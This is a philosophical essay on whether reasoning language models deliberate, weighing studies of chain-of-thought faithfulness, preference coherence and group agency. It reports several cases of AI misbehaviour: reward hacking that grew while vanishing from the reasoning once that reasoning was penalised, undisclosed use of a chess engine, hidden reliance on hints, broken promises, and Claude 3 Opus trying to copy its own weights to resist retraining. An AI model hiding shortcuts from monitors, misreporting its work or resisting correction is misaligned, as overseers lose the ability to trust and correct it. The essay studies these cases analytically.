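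Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, describes a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that Claude models route complex problems through a shared internal workspace, while simpler tasks such as tracking syntax happen elsewhere in the network. The contents of the workspace affect what the model goes on to write, and researchers could read some of these contents before the model had written anything. For example, they could see that a model had identified a test scenario as fictional. Sekatskaya regards this as something like deliberation before any text appears. If so, a model's written reasoning could be accurate and still leave out most of its thinking.

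### Whether the reasoning causes the answer

An experimenter can test whether a written step matters by changing it. Changing the 12:10 train's arrival time from 13:40 to 13:20 would mean the woman reaches her meeting at 13:45, and the model might then book that train.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a large experiment of this type. They took correct answers that a model had written in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. Some edits changed a number or an arithmetic operation. Others very confidently stated a wrong answer, ruled out the right answer, or contradicted a premise. Jia and Mu then counted how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer.

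Gemma 2, with nine billion parameters, followed the error in 3.9 per cent of cases in school mathematics, 22.3 per cent in general knowledge questions, and 40.9 per cent in hard reasoning tasks. Its accuracy without edits fell in the same order, from 86.5 to 74.8 to 57.9 per cent. The difficulty of the task mattered far more than the type of edit. Numerical edits misled the model in 3.9 per cent of cases in school mathematics, but in 64.5 per cent of cases in multistep arithmetic from the hard set. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed fewer errors, and difficulty affected it less.

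Jia and Mu's test does not establish their conclusion that a model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. The model could have checked the altered step against the question, which was still in its input, just as someone who finds a wrong arrival time in her notes may correct it from the timetable without having ignored the notes. Jia and Mu used a language model to separate explicit corrections from cases in which the tested model silently passed over the error, but this classifier was unreliable. Depending on its instructions, it classified between 4 and 89 per cent of the continuations that avoided the error as silent. Two human readers, who nearly always agreed with each other, found more silent cases than the classifier did under its standard instructions.

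An edit may also have no effect because of redundancy between steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that intervening on single steps revealed little, because a model can recover the right answer from other steps even when an important one is missing.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that when a model reads a finished chain of reasoning, it mostly follows any explicit statement of the answer and pays less attention to the steps before it. Some of Jia and Mu's edits stated a wrong answer outright, so a model could have gone wrong by copying that answer rather than by following the edited reasoning. But copying cannot explain most of their results, because on the hard tasks all five kinds of verbal edit misled the model at similar rates, between 32 and 44 per cent.

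A more informative test replaces a step with one that leads to a different, predictable answer. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3 models lists of facts about invented names. Suppose the tutor of Dax is Wug, the neighbour of Wug is Fep, and the neighbour of Lorp is Zill. Asked for the neighbour of Dax's tutor, the model writes "Wug" as its first step and then answers "Fep". The experimenters also run a version in which Dax's tutor is Lorp, record the activations where the model writes "Lorp", and insert them into the original run in place of the activations for "Wug". The text still contains "Wug", but if the model uses its representation of that step, it should now answer "Zill".

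In the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the answer changed to the predicted name in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent when the experimenters inserted the same activations at random places. These results are strong evidence that a written step can work as a premise, because the answer changed to the one that followed from the new content. However, the model could not have learned the invented facts beforehand, so it needed its written steps more than a model answering a familiar question would.

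Replacing the name in the text itself changed the answer in 88.2 per cent of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model depends on its steps. Part of the difference may come from the method of swapping activations. When they swapped the activations of the original fact in the prompt, which should change every answer, only 83 per cent of answers changed. The smaller Qwen3, with 1.7 billion parameters, relied less on its written steps as the chains grew longer. Swaps worked in 68.4 per cent of cases with two-step chains and 29.7 per cent with six-step chains.

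Late reasoning steps often seem to have no effect on a model's answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated how probable each answer was after each step. Reasoning models typically moved, often in a single step, from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer well before they stopped reasoning. The remaining steps left the probability of that answer unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 per cent, with little loss of accuracy. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested one class of steps that had seemed unnecessary by replacing their words with words from reasoning about another problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when neighbouring or random steps were replaced.

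A model can deliberate and still end its reasoning with steps that don't affect its decision. Suppose the booking model chooses the 11:40 when it works out the time of 14:05, then writes another page of checks that change nothing. The calculation still produced the decision. But if the model had chosen the 11:40 before writing its first line, the whole text would be a justification after the fact.

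### Whether the reasoning states what moved the answer

Even if a model's written steps help cause its answer, something the model does not mention may also have influenced that answer. Researchers test for this by asking a model multiple-choice questions, then asking them again with a hint, such as a note that a professor prefers answer C. If the model changes its answer to C, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the note.

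Suppose a model answers 200 questions with hints in the prompts and changes 50 of its answers to match the hints. If it mentions the hint in 8 of those 50 cases, it has disclosed its reliance on hints 16 per cent of the time. Researchers need to repeat the questions without hints, because some answers would have changed anyway. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 experiment by Chen and others in which reasoning models disclosed their reliance on hints less than 20 per cent of the time. They also cite Arcuschin and others, who found reasoning that misrepresented the basis for a model's answers even when nobody had planted anything in the prompt.

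A model that does not mention a hint may be like Siegel's customer at the post office, who responds to the clerk's manner without being able to say what she is responding to. Alternatively, the information may be available to the model, which has learned in training to leave it out. The hint test cannot distinguish these explanations, but Google has reported a case in which training made a model's reasoning less open.

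Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were instances of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

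During the run, hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline.

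A rough calculation shows how misleading the 61 per cent is by itself. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, about 89 of them mentioned in the reasoning. If hacks increased in line with the associated features, there would be 126 at the end, about 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Someone who monitored only the vocabulary would think the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though hacks had become more common and unmentioned hacks had risen about fourfold, from 11 to 46.

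A person's stated reasons can differ from her operative reasons, the ones she acts on. In Google's run, training made the model less likely to state a reason but no less likely to act in the way that reason would explain. A model can therefore take a shortcut without openly mentioning it. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Besides penalties, a model's own control over its chain of thought can shape this text. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark for such control.

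The figures do not show what caused the silent hacks. The model may still have been considering how to get a high score, but only in its activations, or hacking may have become a habit that no longer depended on such consideration. An experimenter could test this with a version of the devaluation test, by convincing the model that its grader no longer gives credit for a certain shortcut. If the model stopped using that shortcut, its belief about the grader was probably an operative reason all along. If it continued, it was probably acting out of habit.

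### Whether the conclusion governs the act

A test for akrasia in a reasoning model compares the option the model judges best with the one it takes. Suppose the model writes that the 11:40 is the best train, all things considered, and then books the 12:10. This looks like akrasia, but the model may instead have filled in the booking form incorrectly or picked an improbable token by chance. It may also have changed its mind after writing the conclusion, or used "best" to mean only what most travellers would prefer.

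An experimenter can check some of these explanations by having the model write its judgement before each of many bookings. Suppose it judges the 11:40 best in 160 trials but fails to book it in 40 of them. If the experimenter then tells it directly to book the 11:40 in another 160 trials and it succeeds in 158, difficulty with the form would explain only about 2 of the 40 failures.

She can also look for a pattern in the other cases. If the 12:10 was at the top of the list in most of them, the model probably tends to pick the first option, and this tendency sometimes overrides its judgement. The overtrained rats that kept pressing a lever for food they had learned to avoid behaved similarly.

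If the judgement and the booking always match, the model may still have chosen the train first and then written a judgement to fit. To find out, the experimenter can replace the final sentence of the reasoning and calculate

P(books the 11:40 when the conclusion names the 11:40) − P(books the 11:40 when the conclusion names the 12:10)

A result close to 1 means that the conclusion determines the booking, and a result close to 0 means that something else does. A model that reasons well might score below 1 because it could notice that the planted conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps.

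Several experiments come close to this test. In Everitt and colleagues' tower-building task, Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended an extra measurement and then failed to take it, but this is one example from an old model. Yamin and colleagues compared medical decisions with stated probabilities, but the probability that a patient is ill is not a judgement about what to do. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, o3 broke its promises. This would be akrasia only if the model had judged that it ought to keep them, and it may never have intended to.

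*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) gives a more recent example. OpenAI's Astra model had to play chess as a test of its ability, on a computer where the chess engine Stockfish was available. It used Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and did not disclose its use of the engine in its final output.

Hoang suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. In a second version, the instructions linked to a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. Astra read the definition and did not use the engine in any of five games. Five games is a small sample, but if Astra were still using the engine half the time, it would have only about a 3 per cent chance of playing all five without it.

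The experiment shows that a written definition can change what the model does. It doesn't show akrasia, because in the first version Astra may have judged that the engine was allowed. To test for akrasia, an experimenter could ask Astra before each game whether using the engine would be legitimate, then look for games in which it said no and used the engine anyway.

### Whether the reasons are the model's own

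Some philosophers would deny that a reasoning model had deliberated even if it passed all three tests. In such a model, the reasoning steps would cause its answers, its output would report what influenced it, and its conclusions would govern its actions.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) makes the denial as part of an argument about moral responsibility. Keshet argues that only agents that can make commitments can be responsible for what they do, and that making a commitment requires having mental states that mean something to the agent itself and being able to recognise actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks the outputs of language models likewise get their meaning from the models' users and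 designers.

Keshet extends the argument to reasoning models. Such a model may generate several lines of thought and select one, but it selects by likelihood, consistency or an external score, without recognising any of them as a reason. It may give different answers on different runs, but Keshet regards this variation as randomness, which does not make the model the author of its choice.

This description fits some systems better than others. In one method Keshet cites, the model answers the same question several times, and a vote outside the model's text selects the most common answer. The booking model, by contrast, compares the two trains within its reasoning, and the earlier experiments suggest that such steps can affect the result. Keshet also describes training as predicting text that people have written, with the model never continuing from its own output. That is true of pretraining,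 but reasoning models trained by reward do learn from text they have generated. These points weaken the claim that reasons never guide the outputs, but they do not show that the model owns its reasons.

Giving a model the same choice many times would test the argument about randomness. If the model chooses between two trains 100 times and picks each about half the time, with the same instructions and reasoning in every run, then a random draw determines each choice, as Keshet says. But if it picks the 11:40 in 99 of 100 runs, and switches to the 12:10 in 99 of 100 after learning that the meeting starts an hour later, chance explains very little of its choices.

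List offers a less demanding standard. An agent has free will if it acts on intentional states such as beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those states. Control means that the agent would not perform the action without the intention, and would perform it with the intention in other similar circumstances. A person who signs a contract in normal circumstances meets this standard, but a sleepwalker does not. List sees good reasons to view many AI systems as intentional agents, but does not try to settle whether any current system has free will.

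An experimenter could test the first condition on control in the booking model by changing the decision in the text and checking whether the booking changes too. To test the second, she could vary the wording and layout of the request and check whether the same decision still leads to the same booking. Even if the model passed both tests, it might not be deliberating. List allows an agent's evaluation of its options to be fast and instinctive, so a system with only belief-based rationality could meet List's standard.

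Sekatskaya argues that current language models already show weak reasons-responsiveness, an idea from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent is weakly responsive if there is some situation in which it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would do so, even if it doesn't always act on the best reasons. Sekatskaya gives the example of someone who has to comment on a friend's mediocre novel while being honest, helpful and harmless. No fixed rule determines the right compromise, so a model that handles such requests well has to weigh the considerations in each case.

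Sekatskaya also cites a 2024 study of the model Claude 3 Opus by Greenblatt and others. In one setting, the model tried to copy its own weights to another location between 35 and 80 per cent of the time when it had information about a new training objective, compared with 0.5 per cent when it did not. Sekatskaya thinks the information gave the model a reason to protect its values, but it could also have reminded the model of stories about machines that escape.

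Hoang's chess experiment seems to meet the standard of weak reasons-responsiveness, as long as Astra recognised the definition as a reason. The dispute with Keshet depends largely on what counts as recognising a reason. A system that recognises the definition as a reason should respond to its content and to facts that affect its relevance. An experimenter could check this by replacing the definition with one that counts tools as part of the model's ability, or by adding that the definition belongs to a different test. Either change should lead Astra to use the engine again. If it still avoided the engine, it would probably be reacting to the presence of a document about ability, and Keshet's description would fit better.

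Further tests are needed to establish whether the model owns its decision. A person who decides on the 11:40 train treats the matter as settled, arranges her morning around it, and needs a reason to reopen it. If she learns that the meeting is online, she cancels the taxi as well as the train. An experimenter could give the booking model a memory and check whether it treats its choice the same way a week later, and whether it resists a planted note that it chose the 12:10. If it just accepted the latest entry in its memory, that would support Keshet. Sekatskaya might not be surprised by this result, since she regards current reasoning models only as emergent agents and thinks genuine agents will need a lasting memory and stable values.

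All these experiments would still leave part of the disagreement unresolved. Keshet could accept that a model responds to every relevant reason and stands by its decisions, yet maintain that the model's words mean nothing to it. Sekatskaya is a functionalist, so if the model's internal states played the same causal roles as a person's beliefs and intentions, she would count them as beliefs and intentions.

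## Whether reasoning can make an agent's attitudes coherent

Suppose a woman decides to catch the 11:40 train, then remembers that she also intends to have lunch with her sister at noon. She knows she can't do both, so her attitudes conflict, and it seems that a moment's thought will resolve the conflict. Broome observed that people who write about rationality usually assume that anyone who knows what it requires can meet the requirement by reasoning, and so they describe only the requirements.

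Much of economics depends on the assumption that reasoning can make attitudes coherent. Choice theorists propose axioms such as transitivity but rarely explain how anyone comes to satisfy them. Behavioural economists often attribute inconsistent choices to errors of reasoning, which implies that someone who reasoned better would choose consistently. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, tested this assumption with a mathematical model of Broome's theory. They found that reasoning, as Broome understands it, can achieve some requirements of rationality but not others.

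### A mind as a set of attitudes

In the model, an agent's mind at any moment is a set of attitudes. As in Broome's notation, each attitude has a type and a content, except that a preference has two contents, the preferred option and the one it is preferred to. A requirement of rationality sorts all possible sets of attitudes into those that meet it and those that don't. Most of the familiar requirements are of three kinds.

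A closedness requirement requires an agent who has certain attitudes to have a further one. Transitivity is an example, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A consistency requirement forbids having every attitude in a certain set, such as the belief that it will rain and the belief that it won't. A completeness requirement requires having at least one attitude in a certain set. For example, if preferences must be complete, a person must prefer the red umbrella to the green one, prefer the green one to the red one, or be indifferent between them.

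A reasoning rule consists of a set of premise attitudes P and a conclusion attitude c. Applying the rule to a mind C gives

C with c added, if C contains every attitude in P

C unchanged, otherwise

An agent reasons by applying its rules until they add nothing new. Dietrich and his coauthors ask what the rules could achieve, not whether they are correct. A set of rules achieves a requirement if every agent that follows the rules ends up meeting it, whatever attitudes the agent started with.

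The rules should also preserve consistency, meaning they never make a consistent mind inconsistent. A mind is consistent if it could become fully rational just by gaining attitudes. Someone might intend to attend a conference and believe that she must register, but not intend to register. She is irrational but consistent, because she only has to add an intention. The woman with plans for both the train and lunch is inconsistent, because she has to give something up.

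### What adding attitudes can achieve

For any theory of rationality, some set of rules achieves all its closedness requirements and preserves consistency. The proof turns each closedness requirement into a rule. If rationality requires anyone with the attitudes in P to have c as well, the agent gets a rule that adds c whenever it has those attitudes.

A consistent agent stays consistent when it reasons with these rules. If an agent's attitudes are consistent, some fully rational mind contains them all. That mind meets every closedness requirement, so it also contains every attitude the rules add, and the enlarged set is therefore consistent.

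An agent with a separate rule for every requirement would need an enormous number of rules. It could use fewer rules by reasoning in more steps. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to D. It can reach a preference for A over D by applying the ordinary transitivity rule twice. With a special rule for chains of four options, it would need only one step, but it would have to store that rule too.

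Dietrich and colleagues prove, however, that no set of reasoning rules achieves any consistency requirement. An agent that breaches such a requirement holds a combination of attitudes that the requirement forbids. Its rules only add attitudes, so it still holds that combination when it finishes reasoning.

Reasoning can even make matters worse. The woman with the umbrellas prefers red to green, blue to red, and green to blue. If she reasons from her preferences for blue over red and red over green, she comes to prefer blue to green, but she still prefers green to blue. The other pairs work the same way, so she ends up preferring each umbrella to each of the others and, if she continues, to itself. Her preferences are then transitive, but she can't use them to choose an umbrella.

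An agent can easily satisfy a completeness requirement with a rule that has no premises, such as "always come to prefer green to blue". Suppose a woman prefers a blue umbrella to a red one and the red one to a green one, but has never compared blue with green. The rule fills this gap, but it also creates a cycle, because she now prefers blue to red, red to green, and green to blue. She could instead have reasoned by transitivity to a preference for blue over green. Someone who had never compared any of the umbrellas would have no preferences to reason from.

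Under a completeness requirement, an agent must have at least one attitude from a list. To achieve this, a set of reasoning rules must give at least one of those attitudes even to an agent that starts with no attitudes at all. Because the rules need no prior attitudes to produce it, they produce it in every agent, including one whose other attitudes rule it out. Rules that preserve consistency therefore cannot achieve a completeness requirement if each attitude on its list could be ruled out by others. In plausible theories of rationality, almost every attitude can be ruled out in this way.

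One response is to drop completeness, which many people do not regard as a requirement of rationality. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2023), in *Abstract rationality*, allow for theories that require only consistency and closedness. Under such a theory, an agent with consistent attitudes can become fully rational through reasoning, because it can add the attitudes that closedness requires without creating a conflict. Reasoning fails only when the agent's attitudes already conflict, which could happen in a machine if two sensors give conflicting readings.

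### Buridan's ass

Some requirements that resemble completeness are harder to give up. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay. It has no reason to go to one rather than the other, so it stays where it is and starves.

Buridan's donkey is indifferent between two bales of hay and prefers either to starving. Rationality seems to require it to intend to go to one of the bales, but not to either in particular. This is a conditional completeness requirement, since an agent with the donkey's beliefs and preferences must have at least one of two intentions, to go to the first bale or to go to the second.

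Broome's solution is that the donkey can have two correct rules, one leading from its attitudes to an intention to go left and the other to an intention to go right, and is free to choose which to apply. Dietrich and colleagues object that nothing in its reasoning stops it from applying both. If it did, it would have two conflicting intentions and no way to reason itself out of either, which could be as bad as having no intention.

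Giving the donkey only the rule for going left would save it in the story. But if it already intended to go right, the rule would give it a conflicting intention. A better rule would have it intend to go left only if it does not already intend to go right. On Broome's account, however, the donkey could not reason with this rule, because nobody can reason from the absence of an attitude.

The donkey could instead start from the belief that it has no intention yet. It would then have to reason about its own mind and hold this belief whenever it lacked an intention. Dietrich and his coauthors think the reply closest to Broome's own view is that automatic processes remove the surplus intention.

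This is a very small problem for a programmer. If Pettit's robot is equally far from two fallen cylinders, one line of code can check whether the robot has a target and, if not, choose the cylinder on the left.

### Programs that can delete

The negative results therefore depend on two restrictions. Rules never remove attitudes, and they never start from the absence of an attitude.

Someone who believes that it will rain must lack the belief that it won't, so achieving consistency would mean reasoning towards the absence of a belief. Someone who prefers neither red to green nor green to red must be indifferent between them, so to achieve completeness, reasoning would have to start from the absence of both preferences. Dietrich and his coauthors note that reasoning could satisfy all three kinds of requirement if the restrictions were lifted.

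Broome's reason for these restrictions is that, in explicit reasoning, a person puts the contents of her attitudes to herself, in words such as "It's going to rain, so I'll take an umbrella". She cannot put the absence of a belief to herself in this way. She can conclude that she ought not to believe that it will rain, but that conclusion is a new belief about a belief she still has. The old belief may then disappear, but Broome does not count this as part of her reasoning.

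Logicians have studied changes of belief without these restrictions. The best-known theory, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, distinguishes three operations on a set of sentences. Expansion adds a sentence and everything that follows from it, much like Broome's reasoning with beliefs. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest. Revision keeps the set consistent by removing a sentence's denial before adding the sentence.

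This theory can help the robot with the conflicting sensors. The robot has stored the sentence, based on its camera, that cylinder 3 is standing at a certain spot, and it also believes that nothing else is there. Together these imply that nothing is lying at that spot, but the pressure sensor now reports that something is. Before the robot can accept this report, it has to remove the belief that nothing is lying there. It also has to give up one of the other two beliefs, because otherwise it could derive the removed one again.

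In AGM theory, which belief an agent gives up depends on how firmly it holds each one, because logic doesn't determine the choice. A robot that relies more on its camera than on its list of objects will conclude that something else is at the spot and go to look for it, while one that relies more on its list will conclude that the camera is wrong.

A program that can delete entries and test for missing ones is therefore free of both restrictions, but it loses some guarantees. If rules only add attitudes and there are finitely many to add, reasoning always ends, and the order of the rules doesn't affect the result. A program that deletes can loop forever. For example, one rule might remove the camera's sentence whenever it conflicts with the sensor's reading, and another might restore it whenever the camera is working.

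When rules test for missing entries, the result can depend on which rule runs first. This is harmless when the robot is choosing between equally good options, but worrying when it affects what the robot believes. The program also has to find a conflict before it can repair it, and no procedure can determine in every case whether a set of first-order sentences is consistent.

Whether deletion counts as reasoning depends partly on how the program chooses what to delete. One program might always delete the older of two conflicting entries. Another might detect that the camera's lens is dirty, infer that its reading is unreliable, and delete the reading for that reason. On Broome's account, the second program could be reasoning until it concludes that it should delete the reading, but the deletion itself would not be reasoning. Pettit might well count the whole process as reasoning, because a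 thought about which propositions conflict would cause the deletion.

This is largely a dispute about a word, like some of the disagreements about inference. However, people and machines do differ in how reliably they change an attitude after concluding that they should. Someone may conclude that she ought to stop believing something and still believe it, whereas an engineer can make the robot delete an entry whenever it concludes that the entry should be deleted.

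People may also be able to resolve conflicts indirectly, through reasoning that starts a process some other mechanism has to finish. Dietrich and colleagues suggest three ways that adding attitudes could make someone lose others. She may come to reject the grounds for a belief, which then fades by itself. A belief may need refreshing from time to time, and a new, conflicting belief may prevent this. Finally, a conclusion she has consciously reached may displace an opposing belief that she had never examined.

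Reasoning models are in a similar position, because they normally add to their written reasoning without removing anything. If a model writes that the 12:10 arrives at 13:40 and then corrects this to 13:20, both times remain in its input. A sentence in the text is not necessarily a belief, so the model may not have two conflicting beliefs. The correction may stop the earlier sentence from influencing the booking, much as a considered conclusion can displace an unexamined belief. But the model has to keep ignoring the earlier time as long as it stays in the text.

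The software around the model can delete the mistake or replace the whole text with a summary. Neither changes the model's weights, so a conflict that comes from its training can return in the next conversation.

### Three judges and an inconsistent court

Pettit thinks some agents need reasoning. His robot stays coherent because its designers made it that way. But a group of people may not stay coherent, even if each member is consistent and the group decides every question by majority vote. Pettit shows this in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* with an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager.

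Three judges have to decide whether to grant an appellant a retrial. The law requires one if and only if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or the police forced the appellant to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge's answers are consistent with the law and with one another, but the majority's answers are inconsistent because the court finds that neither ground for a retrial exists and still grants a retrial.

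The court can avoid this by voting only on the two grounds and deriving the verdict from them, which denies the appellant a retrial, or by voting only on the retrial, which grants one. It could also vote on the questions one at a time and accept whatever follows from its earlier votes. If it first votes for a retrial and then decides that the evidence was admissible, it has to conclude that there was a forced confession, although two of the three judges think there wasn't.

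The same thing can happen to any group that votes on connected questions, even if months pass between the votes. Pettit concludes that such a group has to reason, because its members' consistency does not guarantee its own. Reasoning, in his sense, means looking at the claims the group has committed itself to, noticing when they conflict, and deciding which to give up.

A fixed procedure can keep a group's answers consistent without anyone checking them, but only if someone has decided in advance which questions are the grounds and which is the conclusion. The law has already done this for a court, so a court that always votes on the grounds and derives the verdict will answer these three questions consistently. A company or government keeps facing new questions that turn out to bear on old decisions, and no fixed procedure will have sorted all of them beforehand. Pettit's argument is therefore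 stronger for these groups.

### Systems of many models

Developers increasingly have several language models work on a task together, and such a system could face the same problem as the court. Suppose three models review a program that can be released only if it works, is secure and infringes nobody's copyright. One model marks the program as failing only the first condition, another only the second, and the last only the third.

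All three models therefore oppose the release. But each condition has a two-to-one majority in its favour, so a system that votes on the conditions and derives the decision from the results will release the program.

List (2021) notes in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that a group can hold attitudes that none of its members share. Formal results on voting explain why the court's problem is hard to avoid. A group generally cannot be rational if its view on each question depends only on its members' views on that question.

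List describes a group agent as a kind of artificial intelligence made up of people instead of electronics. A company and a robot both combine information from several sources and need to be rational as a whole to function well.

However, List does not apply the voting results to the relationship between an AI system and the people who build it. The attitudes of a group's members determine the group's attitudes, whereas designers and operators only influence what a system believes or wants. A system of many models is more like a group, because the models' answers and the procedure for combining them determine the system's decision. The voting results should therefore apply to it too.

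List counts a group as an agent only if we need to treat it as one to explain what it does. Pedestrians on a street and workers who go on strike together don't qualify, because their individual aims explain their behaviour well enough. By this standard, a thousand copies of a model answering unrelated questions would not be a group agent, but a team of models that keeps a shared record of its goals and findings, and acts on that record for weeks, might be.

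*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) uses List's account to classify collective agents. Such an account is harder to apply in practice because, as *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out, philosophical theories of group agency generally lack the formal tools to identify collective agents or predict when they will emerge.

Researchers can compare a system with its members without settling whether the system is an agent. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of three models discussed moral dilemmas over several rounds and then reflected on them privately. The models were more utilitarian in groups than alone. According to the paper, aligning each model separately will not be enough to align the group in such cases.

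The models in this experiment changed their judgements through discussion, whereas the court's inconsistency came entirely from counting the votes of judges who did not influence one another. A system that uses both discussion and voting could have both problems.

The court's problem can also arise with a single model. If developers run it several times and take a separate vote on each of several connected questions, the combined answers could be inconsistent even if each run's answers are consistent. The risk is greater if, as Chawla and colleagues suggest, a model can behave like an electorate with several rankings of the same options. Developers could avoid the problem by using the complete set of answers from a single run, or by checking the combined answers for conflicts.

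### Whether reasoning makes language models' preferences more coherent

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences are more coherent when the models reason first. They started from the descriptions of possible states of the world that Mazeika and colleagues had used to fit utility functions. They used seven versions, or tiers, of each of 100 descriptions, ordered from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. For a description of a recession, for example, tier 1 would be the deepest recession and tier 7 the mildest.

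A model then chose between each tier and each of 30 unrelated statements. It made every comparison 20 times, half with the options reversed. If it prefers a moderate recession to some other misfortune, it should also prefer a mild recession to that misfortune. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle, since it prefers the mild recession to the moderate one, the moderate one to the misfortune, and the misfortune to the mild recession.

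For each description and comparison statement, Ajayi and her coauthors calculated how often the model chose each tier. They counted the results as strictly monotonic if this share never fell from one tier to the next. Shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 would pass, but a single drop from 0.6 to 0.5 would make the sequence fail. Each model produced 3,000 such sequences.

On average, only 59.5 per cent of the sequences passed, although the models could identify the better tiers. When they compared two versions of the same description directly, they chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time.

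Six models took the test with and without reasoning. The table shows the percentage of sequences that passed and the percentage with a statistically significant trend across the tiers.

| Model | Passed, without reasoning | Passed, with reasoning | Trend, without reasoning | Trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
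| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 considerably. The smallest with reasoning passed more often than the largest without it. The gains for Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron were small, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less coherent.

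In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of sequences with a clear trend. A completely flat sequence also passes, so a model that chose the comparison statement every time would score 100 per cent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models that had stopped responding to the differences between tiers. A flat sequence isn't incoherent, because one can reasonably prefer world peace to any version of a pay rise, but it is an easier way to pass than tracking seven levels correctly. Counting only the sequences in which the model's choice changes between tier 1 and tier 7 would help to distinguish correct tracking from flat responses.

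Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out structure already present in a model's values but does not create it, because reasoning helped most on topics where the models were already fairly coherent. In the full-size GPT-5.4, for instance, the pass rate rose from 56 to 90 per cent for descriptions about life and species, but only from 7 to 10 per cent for religion.

This is weak evidence, because the test contained only four descriptions about life and species and one about religion. Across sizes of GPT-5.4, the least coherent model gained the most, which suggests the opposite.

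In the experiment, the model made each comparison in a separate request, so it could not see its other answers or notice that they formed a cycle. The experiment therefore also does not show that reasoning repaired a conflict between attitudes. Reasoning may instead have led the model to consider the same features of the options each time, which would make its answers more coherent.

### Whether longer reasoning helps more

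If some reasoning makes a model more rational, more reasoning might do so further. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, examined this with a measure of how far a model falls short of the best possible answers:

shortfall = expected utility of the best answers − expected utility of the model's answers

In mathematics, a right answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong answer has a utility of 0, so the shortfall is the proportion of wrong answers.

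Three models with seven or eight billion parameters were tested with different lengths of reasoning. On school mathematics, the shortfall of one of them, Tülu 3, was 0.858 with no reasoning, 0.152 with 256 tokens and 0.123 with 2,048 tokens, so nearly all of the reduction came from the first 256 tokens. On harder problems, the shortfall fell from 0.844 to 0.311, mostly within the first 512 tokens. On competition problems, longer reasoning helped much less. These models are very small by current standards, so the point at which their gains levelled off is weak evidence of how long a leading model should reason.

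Voting over several answers also helped. When the number of votes rose from 2 to 32, the shortfall on the harder problems fell from 0.333 to 0.182 for Tülu 3 and from 0.451 to 0.212 for Llama 3.1. The court's difficulty could not arise here because each problem had its own right answer and did not depend on the others.

Qian and He call a shortfall irrational, but their measure does not test coherence. A model that always makes the same mistake about fractions could have consistent beliefs and still get many answers wrong. Their results support the view that reasoning helps models reach good answers, up to a point, but do not show whether it removes conflicts among a model's attitudes.

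To test that directly, an experimenter could find three options that a model ranks in a cycle, show the model its three choices, and let it reason about them. She could then ask for the choices again, both in the same conversation and in a new one. If the cycle disappeared in the first conversation but came back in the second, the model would have worked out a coherent ranking without losing the tendency that produced the cycle. She could also give the model a stored list of its preferences, with permission to delete entries, and check whether it deleted one of the three preferences in the cycle and still followed the new ranking a week later.

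## Whether deliberation has to be conscious

A woman who works out which of three umbrellas she prefers is usually conscious of doing so, but a program that finds a cycle in a stored list of preferences and deletes an entry may not be conscious of anything. Whether that rules out deliberation depends on what "conscious" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

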